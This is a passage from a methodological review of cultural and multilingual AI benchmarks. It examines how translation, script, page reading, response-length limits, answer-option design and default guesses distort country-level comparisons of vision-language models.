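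For each language, the team estimated the difficulty of each question with a Rasch model and compared it with the question's difficulty in English. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages (63 questions for MGSM). If the anchors were on average 0.8 harder in Swahili than in English, for instance, the method would subtract 0.8 from the Swahili difficulty of each of the remaining questions. A question that was 2.0 harder in Swahili would then have a corrected shift of 1.2.

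On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the Global MMLU items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. The mean size of the shift, apparently over all tested items and not just the flagged ones, was 1.14 log-odds for MGSM and 1.50 for Global MMLU. Dhar and colleagues estimated that this equals about 22 percentage points for an item of medium difficulty, and about 38 points for flagged items. On Global MMLU, the share of flagged items ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili.

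The share of flagged items is a poor measure of how much the items changed. Global MMLU had larger shifts than MGSM but fewer flagged items, presumably because most models gave the same right or wrong answer to many of its questions, which makes their difficulty hard to estimate. Similarly, science questions kept their difficulty ranking across languages better than other questions, yet questions in science, technology and mathematics were flagged most often (45%, against 24% in the humanities).

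The mean shifts are also somewhat inflated because they ignore direction, so estimation error alone keeps them above zero. With 100 models, error would produce an average shift of at least 0.2 for an item that half the models get right, and at least 0.5 for one that 95% get right. Many of the models are probably variants of the same few systems, which would make the true error larger. Even so, shifts of more than 1 are too large to dismiss as estimation error.

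Shifts with a mean size of 1.14 log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.4 if they follow a bell curve. If they are also independent and as likely to help as to hurt, they mostly cancel over 100 templates. The remaining error is about 0.14 log-odds, or 3 to 4 percentage points at medium difficulty, which is too small to produce a 20-point gap between countries. A small set of anchors would be unreliable, though, because with ten anchor pairs that varied this much, the margin of error would be about 0.9 log-odds, larger than model 1's entire gap.

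Shifts in difficulty that all go in the same direction are more dangerous, and this method can't detect them. If translation made every Swahili item one unit harder, the rankings would stay the same. The anchors would also be one unit harder, so the correction would remove the whole shift. Models would then appear weaker in Swahili, while item difficulty would appear unchanged.

In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues write that matching groups on ability is "ill-defined" in their setting because language itself affects how well models perform, and they give this as a reason for not running a formal DIF test. Yet they report one in the main paper, arguing that anchor items remove the need to assume equal ability. This is true only if the anchor items are equally hard in both languages, which stable rankings don't establish. The study provides good evidence that some items shift relative to others,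 but no evidence about whether a language version is harder as a whole.

The paper also describes DIF as language-specific bias, without an expert review to distinguish bad translations from fair items. In a 1999 review of this kind, which Dhar and colleagues recount, Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci traced DIF in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity. An editor can fix the first two by rewriting the item, but the third may be what a cultural benchmark is meant to test.

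### Asking a language model to rate difficulty

A cheaper method is to have a language model rate the difficulty of every item. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested this on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. ENEM's official difficulty values come from the answers of large numbers of students. Ten models read each question in English translation, with descriptions in place of any pictures, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10.

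The models rated question difficulty poorly. With its best prompt, the best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the official values. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any model's ratings. All the models underestimated the difficulty, OpenAI's o3 by around 3 points, and errors were larger on questions that originally had pictures.

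Brant and colleagues then added the words "students in" and a country's name to the prompt, for seven countries and four models. The ratings shifted slightly but consistently, over a range of about 0.35 points, and the pattern differed between models. Only Llama-3's shifts followed the countries' ranks in the PISA reading tests, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven countries. This is not reassuring, because Llama-3 was the worst of the ten models at ranking the questions. If rank 1 is the best, the sign of the correlation also means that Llama-3 rated the questions as easier for students in weaker countries.

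These prompts changed the students' country but kept the questions Brazilian, so the experiment shows that a country's name can move a rating for no good reason, but not how a model would rate questions about different countries. Ratings of cultural questions can also reflect gaps in the model's information. A model that has little information about Ethiopia may rate Ethiopian questions as hard. An analyst who then adjusts for difficulty would subtract the effect of that missing information from the performance gap and wrongly conclude that the model treats Ethiopia fairly. A model could also underestimate the difficulty of an Ethiopian question because it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

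Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models has the same weakness. Brant and colleagues mention work by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos in which difficulties estimated this way correlated highly with those for people. Such estimates are useful for ordering the questions within one test. But a correlation stays the same if every difficulty rises by the same amount, so it can't show whether one country's test is harder than another's. If all the models learned from the same web pages, questions about whatever those pages leave out will look difficult.

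### Models for pictures and text

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, extends these methods by dividing both competence and difficulty into parts for the image and the text. They ran each question with the image and the text, with only one of them, and with neither. In their formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a base part that always applies, an image part and a text part that each apply when the model receives that input, and a joint part that applies only when it receives both. Each part has its own competence, discrimination and difficulty.

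The study looked for items that can be answered without the picture. It didn't compare countries. Fitting the same formula to each country's items could show whether a model that lags on Ethiopia falls behind on the text, the image or the combination. But the proof about adding k applies to each part of the formula separately, so comparing countries would require settling four unknown constants instead of one.

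## Separating language, script and exam style from cultural knowledge

A physics question about a projectile has the same answer in Tokyo and Taipei. If a model gets it right on a Taiwanese exam paper and wrong on a Japanese one, the cause could be the language, the writing system, the page layout or the way each country sets its exams, none of which involves knowledge about Japan. Questions about food or customs are written in the same languages and scripts, so the same factors can contribute to any performance gap between countries. Some of these factors can be varied one at a time, unlike item difficulty as a whole.

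### Language and script

In *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same questions in different languages. They translated 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions from English into nine other languages, including Arabic, Thai and Korean. Models received each question either as typed text with separate pictures or as one screenshot of the text and pictures together.

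With typed text, language made little difference to the best models' scores. The standard deviation of GPT-5's scores across the ten languages was 1.0% of its average score with typed text and 3.7% with screenshots. For GLM-4.5V, an open Chinese model, the figure rose from 5.4% to 27.2%. The team then gave some models the screenshot together with the correct text. For the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the average score from 35% to 42% and cut the spread between languages from about 22% of the average to 4%, so most of its language gap came from trouble reading the screenshots.

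Gao and colleagues also trained this model to read random words in several languages, and its screenshot score rose to 41%. They take this as further evidence that reading is the bottleneck. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment, because the model's score with typed text rose more, from 39% to 47%, and better reading of screenshots can't explain that.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025) found that models read vertical Japanese less well than horizontal Japanese, and that training on artificial images of text helped models that previously couldn't handle vertical text. *Centurio* (2025) suggests that reading other scripts adequately may take orders of magnitude more training images than it used. It also warns that translating a benchmark's questions leaves the text inside its images in English.

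### EuraGovExam in detail

*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 8,000 scanned multiple-choice questions from civil-service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. Annotators cut each question out of the original document by hand, keeping its language, typeface and layout. The models received only this image and a short instruction to finish with "The answer is" and a letter. Much of the test has little to do with culture, since its 17 subjects include chemistry, mathematics and engineering as well as law and history.

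Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 87.0%, followed by GPT-5 at 85.8%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 44.7%. The regional averages in the paper's text differ from those in its results table for the same 28 models.

| Region | Questions | Average in the text | Average from the results table | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 560 | 57% | 61% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
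| European Union | 1,920 | 52% | 55% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| South Korea | 2,448 | 42% | 46% | 91.1% | 75.3% |
| India | 1,024 | 38% | 37% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Japan | 2,048 | 35% | 38% | 87.6% | 29.6% |

Japan is the hardest region according to the paper's text, but it is about level with India in the results table. On the project's website, also called *EuraGovExam*, India is last with 50% and Taiwan is first with 73%. A second table in the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.1% for Taiwan and 31.3% for Japan. The figures above are probably correct, because weighting them by the number of questions reproduces the model's published overall score of 68.5%.

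Kim and colleagues conclude that region matters more than subject. For each model, they calculated the variance of its five regional scores and of its 17 subject scores. Averaged over all models, the regional variance was 160.5 and the subject variance was 64.2, a ratio of 2.5. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, account for nearly 30% of the regional variance, but the ratio would still be a little over 2 without them.

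The meaning of the ratio is less clear. Kim and colleagues attribute it to "nation/script", but regional variance would also increase if the Taiwanese exam were easier than the Japanese one. They acknowledge that the exams differ in subject mix and difficulty, and that the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The sources also differ, since the EU questions are official samples rather than real exams, which the EU's recruitment office generally doesn't publish.

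All 28 models got the same 50 questions wrong, of which 30 were Indian and none Taiwanese. These questions are a good place to look for errors in the answer key, but correcting all 30 Indian ones would add only 3 points to a model's Indian score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, o3 and o4-mini each scored 14 to 18 points lower on India than on their next-lowest region, so most of the gap would remain. This gap appears in models from two developers, which makes it more reliable than the much larger Japanese gap in Gemini 3 Pro. However, a harder Indian exam could produce a gap that all five models share.

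### Gemini 3 Pro and Japan

Gemini 3 Pro's 68-point gap between Taiwan and Japan is the largest in the study. Kim and colleagues see it as a sign that newer models still struggle with Japanese documents, citing vertical writing, the mix of Chinese characters and Japanese syllabic signs, and furigana (small signs that show how a character is pronounced). But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored about 88% on the same pages. For this explanation to hold, Gemini 3 Pro would have to have lost most of its predecessor's ability to read Japanese exams while improving slightly on Taiwanese and European ones.

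Trouble reading Japanese could explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop on Japan, but that would be odd. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page gives the model 153 on a general capability index, compared with 145 for Google's June 2025 model, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also lost 16 points on South Korea, where Japanese writing can't be the cause.

Gemini 3 Pro's Japanese score of 30% is more likely a scoring artefact, though this is an inference. EuraGovExam limits the length of every reply and marks it wrong if the final line is missing or not in the required format. Gemini 3 Pro would score 30% if two-thirds of its Japanese replies were marked wrong for these reasons and it matched its predecessor's accuracy on the rest. A model that reasons at length is more likely to lose marks this way than one that answers immediately.

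Other scores also suggest lost answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 7.1% on Japan, where blind guessing would give at least 20%. With 2,048 questions, bad luck can't explain a score that low. Ten of the 28 models scored below 20% on Japan, and six scored below the chance level of 23.7% on the whole test. Random guessing would produce higher scores than these, although Kim and colleagues describe some of them as random guessing. Elsewhere they say that scores below chance indicate answers the program couldn't read or a failure to understand the questions. Four of the ten failed replies they examined closely contained no valid answer, including one from Claude Sonnet 4.

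Those ten cases are only weak evidence that Japanese script is to blame. The paper counts both Japanese cases among six that depend on reading the script or layout, and lists vertical Japanese typesetting as one of the causes. In one of them, o4-mini used the projectile formula for flat ground on a question about a slope. The paper's table classes this purely as a reasoning error, and according to the website, the model read the Japanese text and equations correctly. In the other, Qwen2-VL-72B confused two kinds of transistor in a circuit diagram, which the website attributes to misread symbols and gaps in engineering knowledge, not to vertical writing or furigana. The clearest reading error was in a Taiwanese question, where GPT-4.1 mistook the first character of 顳骨 (temporal bone) for the similar 顱 (skull).

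Kim and colleagues say they have released the models' outputs, so anyone can easily check for a scoring artefact by counting the Japanese replies without a valid letter. If there are hardly any, the gap needs another explanation. If there are over a thousand, researchers should rerun the model on those questions with a higher limit before calling this a national gap.

### How a length limit creates a language gap

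In *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) tested how a limit on response length affects a model's exam performance. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 4,651 exam questions in 11 languages, all presented as images. The model attempted each question eight times, and its most common answer counted. They first limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models write in, and then doubled the limit.

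| Language | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.2% | 73.5% | +17.3 points |
| Chinese | 66.2% | 74.7% | +8.5 points |
| Polish | 55.0% | 57.0% | +2.0 points |
| Bulgarian | 92.0% | 93.5% | +1.5 points |
| French | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0 |

Raising the limit shrank the gap between French and English from 36 points to 18.5, so the lower limit had caused nearly half of it. At the lower limit, 18% of all questions had no readable answer in any of the eight attempts, compared with about 3% at the higher limit. Baxevanakis and Yang removed the remaining failures by appending an answer cue to the unfinished reasoning and forcing the model to choose a letter. Their program also had to convert Cyrillic option labels to Latin ones, because otherwise it would have marked correct answers wrong in some languages but not others.

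Benchmarks can report invalid replies separately from wrong answers. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a collection of exams in many languages, gives the share of replies without a valid answer and the accuracy on the rest. For the model Aya-Vision-32B, about 1% of replies were invalid, and excluding them raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 39.7%. When many replies are invalid, accuracy on the rest can be misleading, because models may reach the output limit mainly on the hardest questions. In that case, raising the limit is better than excluding the invalid replies.

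### When the exams differ

Even with the higher limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 20 points lower in English than in Bulgarian. This was presumably because the English questions were harder and needed longer working, rather than because the model reads Bulgarian better or knows less about English-speaking countries. The team's best system also got 86% of the English questions right on a separate test set, though that system included the forced answers described above.

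Polish shows the effect of exam style more clearly. It had the lowest score of all, 57%, on 100 questions. The results by subject also list 100 questions under "Professional", with scores identical to the Polish ones in all four settings where the paper reports both, so the two sets are almost certainly the same questions. The data therefore can't show whether the low score comes from the language or from the type of exam. If the Polish questions had come from school biology exams, Polish might well have ranked near the middle.

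An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing only exams in the same subject and at the same level, though a Japanese and a Taiwanese biology paper, for example, would still differ. Unlike most benchmarks, real exams have already been taken by people, and the candidates' average scores would provide a human reference score based on far more people than a benchmark could recruit. EuraGovExam contains no candidates' answers or scores, so an analyst would have to request them from the exam authorities.

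### MMAC-bench: the same question in text, image and speech

*MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that changes the form of a question while keeping its meaning. MMAC-bench has 27,000 questions, in ten languages, about China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Teams in each country wrote the questions, which cover nine themes, including food, history and transport.

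A picture question might show West Lake and ask for a local delicacy from the city where the lake is. The text version names West Lake instead of showing it and keeps the same answer options. In a third version, a synthetic voice reads the question aloud. Each version exists in English and at least one local language. If a model answers the text version correctly but the picture version wrongly, it can find the fact when told what the picture shows.

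The 14 models generally did best on text, then pictures, then speech. Part of the text score comes from separate questions that have no picture version, so the reworded picture questions give a cleaner comparison. Language had a less uniform effect. The models often did better in English than in languages with little training material, but for Chinese and Japanese this advantage shrank or reversed. One reason is that some local terms have no standard English form. The name 乌护 (Wuhu), a lineage among the ancestors of the Uyghurs, is rare and ambiguous in English letters, so translating the question makes it harder.

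The form of a question can also reveal which country it is about. Zheng and colleagues recorded the English questions in both a neutral and a local accent. For some countries, Qwen and Gemini did better with the local accent, perhaps because they associate it with the culture. A model that benefits from this cue may know no more about the country than one that doesn't.

MMAC-bench is less suited to comparing countries because it aligns questions across languages and media but not across countries. To remove the effect of language, Zheng and colleagues took each model's best score for a country across its languages. South Korea came first with an average of 64.0%, just ahead of Vietnam with 63.0%, and Mongolia trailed. They suggest that Korean pop culture and heavy use of social media in Vietnam explain the high scores. But each country's team wrote its own questions without fixed templates,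 so Korean questions may be easier than Chinese ones.

The team also measured how often a model gives the same answer in different languages, whether right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 65% of the Mongolian questions when asked in Mongolian and English, and every open model did so for less than half. Low accuracy also reduces agreement, so these figures are not clear evidence that knowledge is tied to a language. If a model's errors are independent across languages and evenly spread over the wrong options, it will give the same answer to 52% of four-option questions when its accuracy is 70% in each language, and to 33% when its accuracy is 50%. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy in both languages.

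### Does the local language give better access to local knowledge?

On CVQA, small open models did much worse in local languages than in English, even though the questions were about local culture. The models may store their knowledge of the culture mainly in English, or they may be bad at the local language in general. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in text-only models.

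They gathered two kinds of question for each of 13 languages. The general questions need no local knowledge, and the cultural ones came from local exams and benchmarks. About 80 models answered both kinds in English and the local language. The measure of interest is a difference between two differences:

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

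The general questions measure how much a model loses just from working in the local language. Subtracting that loss leaves any extra advantage or disadvantage on cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues measured everything in log-odds with a Rasch model. The model's arbitrary constant doesn't affect the differences, because each compares two versions of the same questions.

For Telugu and Nepali, the models scored 1.22 log-odds lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 0.27 lower on cultural ones. The difference of 0.95 is a knowledge gap in favour of the local language, even though the models scored higher in English on both kinds of question. Across the main set of models, scores on general questions were higher in English for every combination of model and language, by 0.79 on average, while the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of combinations.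 The gap was wider for models from the region. In Chinese, it was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak results in a local language often reflect poor command of the language rather than missing knowledge. The size of this effect may be overstated because the general and cultural questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions came from Global MMLU, whose originals are mostly English, and the local versions are translations. The cultural questions were originally in the local language, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers local-language scores on general questions and English scores on cultural ones, both of which increase the knowledge gap.

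The average knowledge gap over the 13 languages is about 0.75 log-odds. If translation caused a loss of 0.38 in each direction, or about 9 percentage points at medium difficulty, it would produce the whole gap without any difference in knowledge. Models may also have seen both sets of original questions in training, which could have a similar effect. However, native speakers rejected poor translations, which makes a loss that large less likely. Translation also doesn't obviously explain why Chinese models have a wider gap in Chinese than other models. The local advantage is probably real but smaller than the published figures. A better control would be general questions first written in the local language, such as physics problems from a national exam.

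### A design that separates the causes

These studies suggest a practical test, which is to ask questions about two countries in both countries' languages, translating as needed, and to supply the text of each page in typed form. Kim and colleagues propose both steps as future work for EuraGovExam. The figures below are invented to show the calculation for law questions from two exams.

| Questions | Page image only | Page image with its text typed out | Text translated into the other language |
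|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese law | 50% | 66% (Japanese) | 64% (Chinese) |
| Taiwanese law | 80% | 82% (Chinese) | 70% (Japanese) |

With images alone, the gap between the Taiwanese and Japanese law exams is 30 points. Supplying the text reduces it to 16, so 14 points come from reading the page. In the typed versions, the model averages 73% in Chinese and 68% in Japanese, so language accounts for 5 of the remaining points. Averaged across both languages, it scores 76% on Taiwanese law and 65% on Japanese law. This 11-point difference comes from the questions themselves, either because the model knows less about Japanese law or because the Japanese exam is harder.

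Testing each country's questions in both languages has an advantage over translating everything into English. If translation lowers scores equally in each direction, it affects both averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. A person should type the text or check the transcription, since unchecked automatic transcription could reintroduce reading errors. The translated version should keep only the figures from the original page, or the model could read the original text instead of the translation.

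The comparisons are fairly precise because every condition uses the same questions. If there are 300 questions per country, and supplying the text changes 15% of answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for the difference between two countries' gains is about 7 points, so a reading effect of 14 points would be detectable but one of 5 points would not.

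Physics questions from the same two exams can help interpret the remaining 11 points. If the same calculation also leaves about 11 points for physics, the Japanese exam is probably harder overall. If it leaves none, the gap in law may reflect weaker knowledge of Japanese law, though the law paper could still be unusually difficult. Candidates' scores on the two law papers would be the best check on that.

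## Separating what a model sees, knows and guesses

*GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues) shows models a video clip of kwagh-hir, a Nigerian theatre of puppets and masquerades, and asks what type of theatre it is. A model may fail because it doesn't recognise the puppets, because it sees them clearly but doesn't know what the performance is, or because it falls back on a default guess, such as "kabuki" for any theatre it can't place. All three failures score zero, but the first calls for better vision and the second for more knowledge. The third can also raise another country's score. If a model always guesses kabuki, for example, it will be right when the clip shows kabuki, which raises its score for Japan.

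### How default guesses create a gap

Suppose each question on a test asks which of four countries a custom comes from. A model can answer 40% of the questions about each country without guessing. On the rest, it picks "United States" if that is an option and guesses at random if it isn't. It scores 100% on questions about the United States, because all its guesses there are correct. On questions about other countries, it scores 40% when the United States is an option and 55% when it isn't. The gap can therefore reach 60 points even though the model has the same knowledge of each country, and its size depends on how often the United States appears as a wrong option.

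Here, the usual correction for random guessing widens a gap that should be zero, because it leaves the American score at 100% and lowers the other to 20%.

Counting the wrong answers shows that the model's errors are skewed toward the United States. On 100 questions about other countries, each with "United States" as a wrong option, the model makes 60 errors and answers "United States" every time it errs. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only 20 of them would be "United States".

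A model that always answers "United States" when unsure would score 100% on the American items even if it knew none of the answers, so no correction to its score can recover what it knows about the United States. Naming the country and asking for the custom, as one form of BLEnD-Vis does, avoids this problem. A less consistent default is easier to correct, such as when an unsure model says "United States" half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options.

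| Items | Right | Wrong: "United States" | Wrong: other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 American items | 70 | not possible | 30 |
| 100 items about another country | 50 | 30 | 20 |

In the second row, the two remaining wrong options attracted 10 answers each, so about 10 of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. That leaves 40 answers the model knew and 60 it didn't. It answered "United States" to 30 of those 60, which gives a default rate of 50%. If it knows a share k of the American answers, its American score should be k + 0.5(1 − k). Setting this equal to 70% gives k = 40%, the same share it knew in the second row, so the 20-point gap disappears.

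This correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no information about it, and that it uses its default equally often for both countries. A wrong answer of "United States" can also be a reasonable mistake, for example about a Canadian suburb, so it is safer to estimate the default rate from countries that look nothing like the United States.

A model's default can be a non-Western country, or a region within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked language models about Indian customs without saying which part of India was meant. The models chose practices from Central India in 25 to 29% of cases, or 1.25 to 1.46 times the expected rate, and mostly chose those from West India less often than expected. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, when GPT-5 made errors that didn't follow a misleading clue planted in the picture, it answered "India" 9.1% of the time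 and "China" 6.7%. These shares are hard to interpret without an expected rate, because a test with many Nepalese and Bangladeshi pictures would produce wrong "India" answers even from a model with no default.

Defaults can also change with the picture. In *World in a Frame*, errors favoured India, China and the United States when dishes were shown on a plain background. When Kim and colleagues put a dish in front of a background from another culture, predictions clustered on countries such as Mexico and Japan instead. A default rate measured on one kind of picture may therefore be wrong for another.

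### Naming the country in a photograph

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, could tell where a photograph came from. It used Country211, which has 100 photographs with GPS locations from each of 211 countries and territories. The models first named the country without any options, then chose it from a list. The wrong options were either four random countries or similar ones, mostly neighbours.

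| Region | No options | Random options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| East Asia | 43.6% | 83.8% | 71.6% |
| North America | 41.9% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 77.5% | 57.9% |
| Southern Africa | 20.4% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 68.0% | 69.7% |

South Asia leads Central America by 38 points when questions have no answer options and by 17.5 when the options are random. When the options are similar, Central America is slightly ahead. Southern Africa scores poorly without options but has the highest score of any region when the options are similar.

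Without options, the models did best on Japan (81%), India (78%), Iceland (69%), Morocco (68%) and the United States (67%). They recognised Nigeria more often than France (47% against 41%). These results support Kadiyala and colleagues' conclusion that the models favour certain popular countries rather than the West as a whole.

The choice of options affects individual countries even more than regions. South Africa's score rose from 83% with random options to 94% with similar ones, while Algeria's fell from 66% to 30%. A model that picks the best-known country on the list when unsure would produce this pattern, since South Africa is more famous than its neighbours and Algeria is less famous than some of its neighbours. But Algeria may also look more like its neighbours than South Africa looks like its own.

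All six models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. Apart from confusing neighbouring countries, they mostly mistook African and rural South American photographs for India. For most North African countries, roughly 80 to 120 of the 600 answers (six models, 100 photographs each) fit this pattern. Even if all 120 had been "India", the correction described above would lower India's score only from 78% to about 69%. Default guesses therefore explain little of India's lead over Algeria, which the models named correctly 10.5% of the time.

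Kadiyala and colleagues also asked the multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. The language changed average accuracy by less than 2 points, barely more than the 1 to 1.2 points by which it varied across repeated experiments. Spanish prompts improved accuracy for Spain but hardly for Latin America, while Portuguese prompts improved it for Brazil and lowered it for Portugal. Rotating the photographs or removing their colour also lowered accuracy, though the paper is inconsistent about which lowered it more. The proprietary models reported lower confidence on the altered photographs, but the open models stayed about as confident as before, so a developer can't use their stated confidence to detect when they have started guessing.

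A few country scores look like marking errors. Namibia scored 0% without answer options but 85% with random ones. The study labelled countries by their two-letter codes, and Namibia's is "NA", which common data software treats as a missing value. The program therefore probably marked every correct answer wrong. Svalbard also scored 0% and Guadeloupe 1.5%, presumably because the models answered "Norway" and "France", which is true because the territories belong to those countries.

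Naming the country where a photograph was taken would be an imperfect test of cultural understanding even if the answers were marked perfectly. Kadiyala and colleagues chose the photographs at random within each country, and they acknowledge that some would be difficult even for local experts, including one whose main clue is a small flag patch. Buildings and written text helped the models most, so a model could identify Thailand from a shop sign without knowing anything about Thai customs, or know a great deal about Guatemala and still fail to place a photograph of a Guatemalan beach.

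### Knowing where a tradition comes from but not what it is

GIMMICK tests both abilities on the same 728 traditions, which come from 144 countries and appear on UNESCO's lists of intangible heritage. Models choose a tradition's region from four options in one task and answer 2,233 open questions about pictures in another. GPT-4o drafted the open questions, and trained annotators checked them. Schneider and colleagues asked these questions with no hint, with the region named, with the country named, and with both named. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

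| Region | Picture questions, no hint | Picture questions, country named | Choosing the region from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | 31.6% | 41.1% | 82.5% |
| Asia and Pacific | 29.9% | 36.6% | 94.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 26.8% | 42.9% | 85.9% |
| Arab states | 25.7% | 39.2% | 88.0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 23.2% | 30.3% | 93.7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 17.4% | 32.5% | 91.3% |

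Without a hint, accuracy on the picture questions is highest for the West, but accuracy at choosing the region is lowest there. GPT-4o placed African traditions in Africa more reliably than it placed Western traditions in the West, yet it correctly answered far fewer questions about the African traditions. A benchmark that measured only region choice would have shown the opposite gap.

A hint naming the region raised GPT-4o's African score by only 0.3 points, presumably because it could already tell that the pictures were African. A hint naming the country raised the score by 15 points and cut the gap with the West from 14 points to 9. This suggests that GPT-4o had some of the knowledge but couldn't tell which African country a picture came from. But naming the country also makes guessing easier, because a model that has learned about only one kind of Nigerian theatre can give that as its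 answer.

The result also depends on how the replies are marked. These scores count a reply as correct only if it begins with the expected answer, which is strict for a rare name like Kwagh-Hir. When GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 100 with partial credit, its own gap between the West and Africa was 16.7 points without a hint and 15.4 with the country named. So spelling doesn't explain the whole gap, but naming the country may have narrowed it less than the strict scores suggest.

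The proprietary models' accuracy also varied by kind of tradition. They answered 30% of the questions about food correctly, but only 10% of those about festivals and 8% of those about rituals. Schneider and colleagues warn that GIMMICK has too few questions to draw conclusions about single countries.

### When the person in the picture is the clue

A model can recognise a dish as Korean from the food or from the Korean person eating it. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) separated these clues with a benchmark called MixCuBe. They collected photographs of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An image generator replaced the person in each photograph with someone who looked African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. GPT-4o, GLM-4v and InternVL had to name the country in the original and edited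 versions.

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points after the edits, but by only 2.0 points when the new person resembled the majority of the country's population, such as a Caucasian person in a British photograph. The smaller drop is a rough estimate of how much the editing itself lowers accuracy, so most of the average drop seems to come from the change of ethnicity.

For the United Kingdom and the United States, nearly every drop was under 15 points. GPT-4o lost more than 40 points in some comparisons for Azerbaijan, and its largest drop for a less-represented culture was 58 points. If the 2,500 pictures are evenly divided, each country has about 33 originals per category, so a 58-point drop corresponds to about 19 photographs. That is too many to be chance, though it is the largest of some 180 comparisons. InternVL changed less, partly because its accuracy was already low, at below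 20% in several categories for Azerbaijan and Myanmar.

Kim and colleagues interpret the small drops for the United States and Britain as a sign of more robust knowledge, but default guesses could also contribute. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure will be right about an American festival regardless of who appears in the picture. Counting how often the models answered "United States" for edited photographs from Azerbaijan and Myanmar would help distinguish the two explanations.

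The models also named Azerbaijani dishes much more accurately than they named Azerbaijan as the country. Many of the dishes, such as plov and kebabs, are common across the region, so a model can recognise the food and still have little basis for choosing Azerbaijan over Turkey. In such cases, a wrong answer about the country is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the food.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

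If a model fails only because it lacks a fact, putting that fact in the prompt should help. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows a particular thing. The things came from speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin, and the wrong candidates were deliberately similar. For a thavil, a South Indian drum, a wrong candidate might be another percussion instrument. Models answered with no help, or with a Wikipedia summary of the thing, a Wikipedia picture of it, or both.

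Without help, many models did much worse on this test than on a similar test of common objects. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell from 82 to 62, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 88 to 79. GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, scored 89 on both. The models tended to do better on concepts from Swahili and Turkish than on those from Chinese, even though more text is available in Chinese.

Nikandrou and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia material only to open models with up to 11 billion parameters. Most of them didn't improve, and many got worse. With the summary in the prompt, every model answered "yes" more often, although the correct answer was "no" 65% of the time. The default guess here is "yes", and a description of a thavil seems to have made the models more likely to identify one in the image.

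When Nikandrou and colleagues replaced the similar candidates with obviously different ones, such as an animal instead of another drink, the summary helped most models or hurt them only slightly. These models could use the text to tell an animal from a drink but not one drum from another. The scores of three others, including Llama 3.2, fell about as much on the easy questions as on the hard ones, so the longer prompt itself may have caused the drop.

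People who didn't know the concepts made better use of the same material. They reached an F1 score of 73 with the text, 75 with the picture and 81 with both, so the Wikipedia entries contained enough information to answer many of the questions. But nobody answered without help, so we can't tell how much the entries improved people's scores.

CROPE also limits the reward for default guesses by using a consistency score. A model gets credit only when it answers both the "yes" and the "no" questions about a picture correctly, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Molmo, which said "yes" to 67% of all questions, got a consistency score of 43%, while GPT-4o got 82%.

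### Describing gestures and behaviour in words

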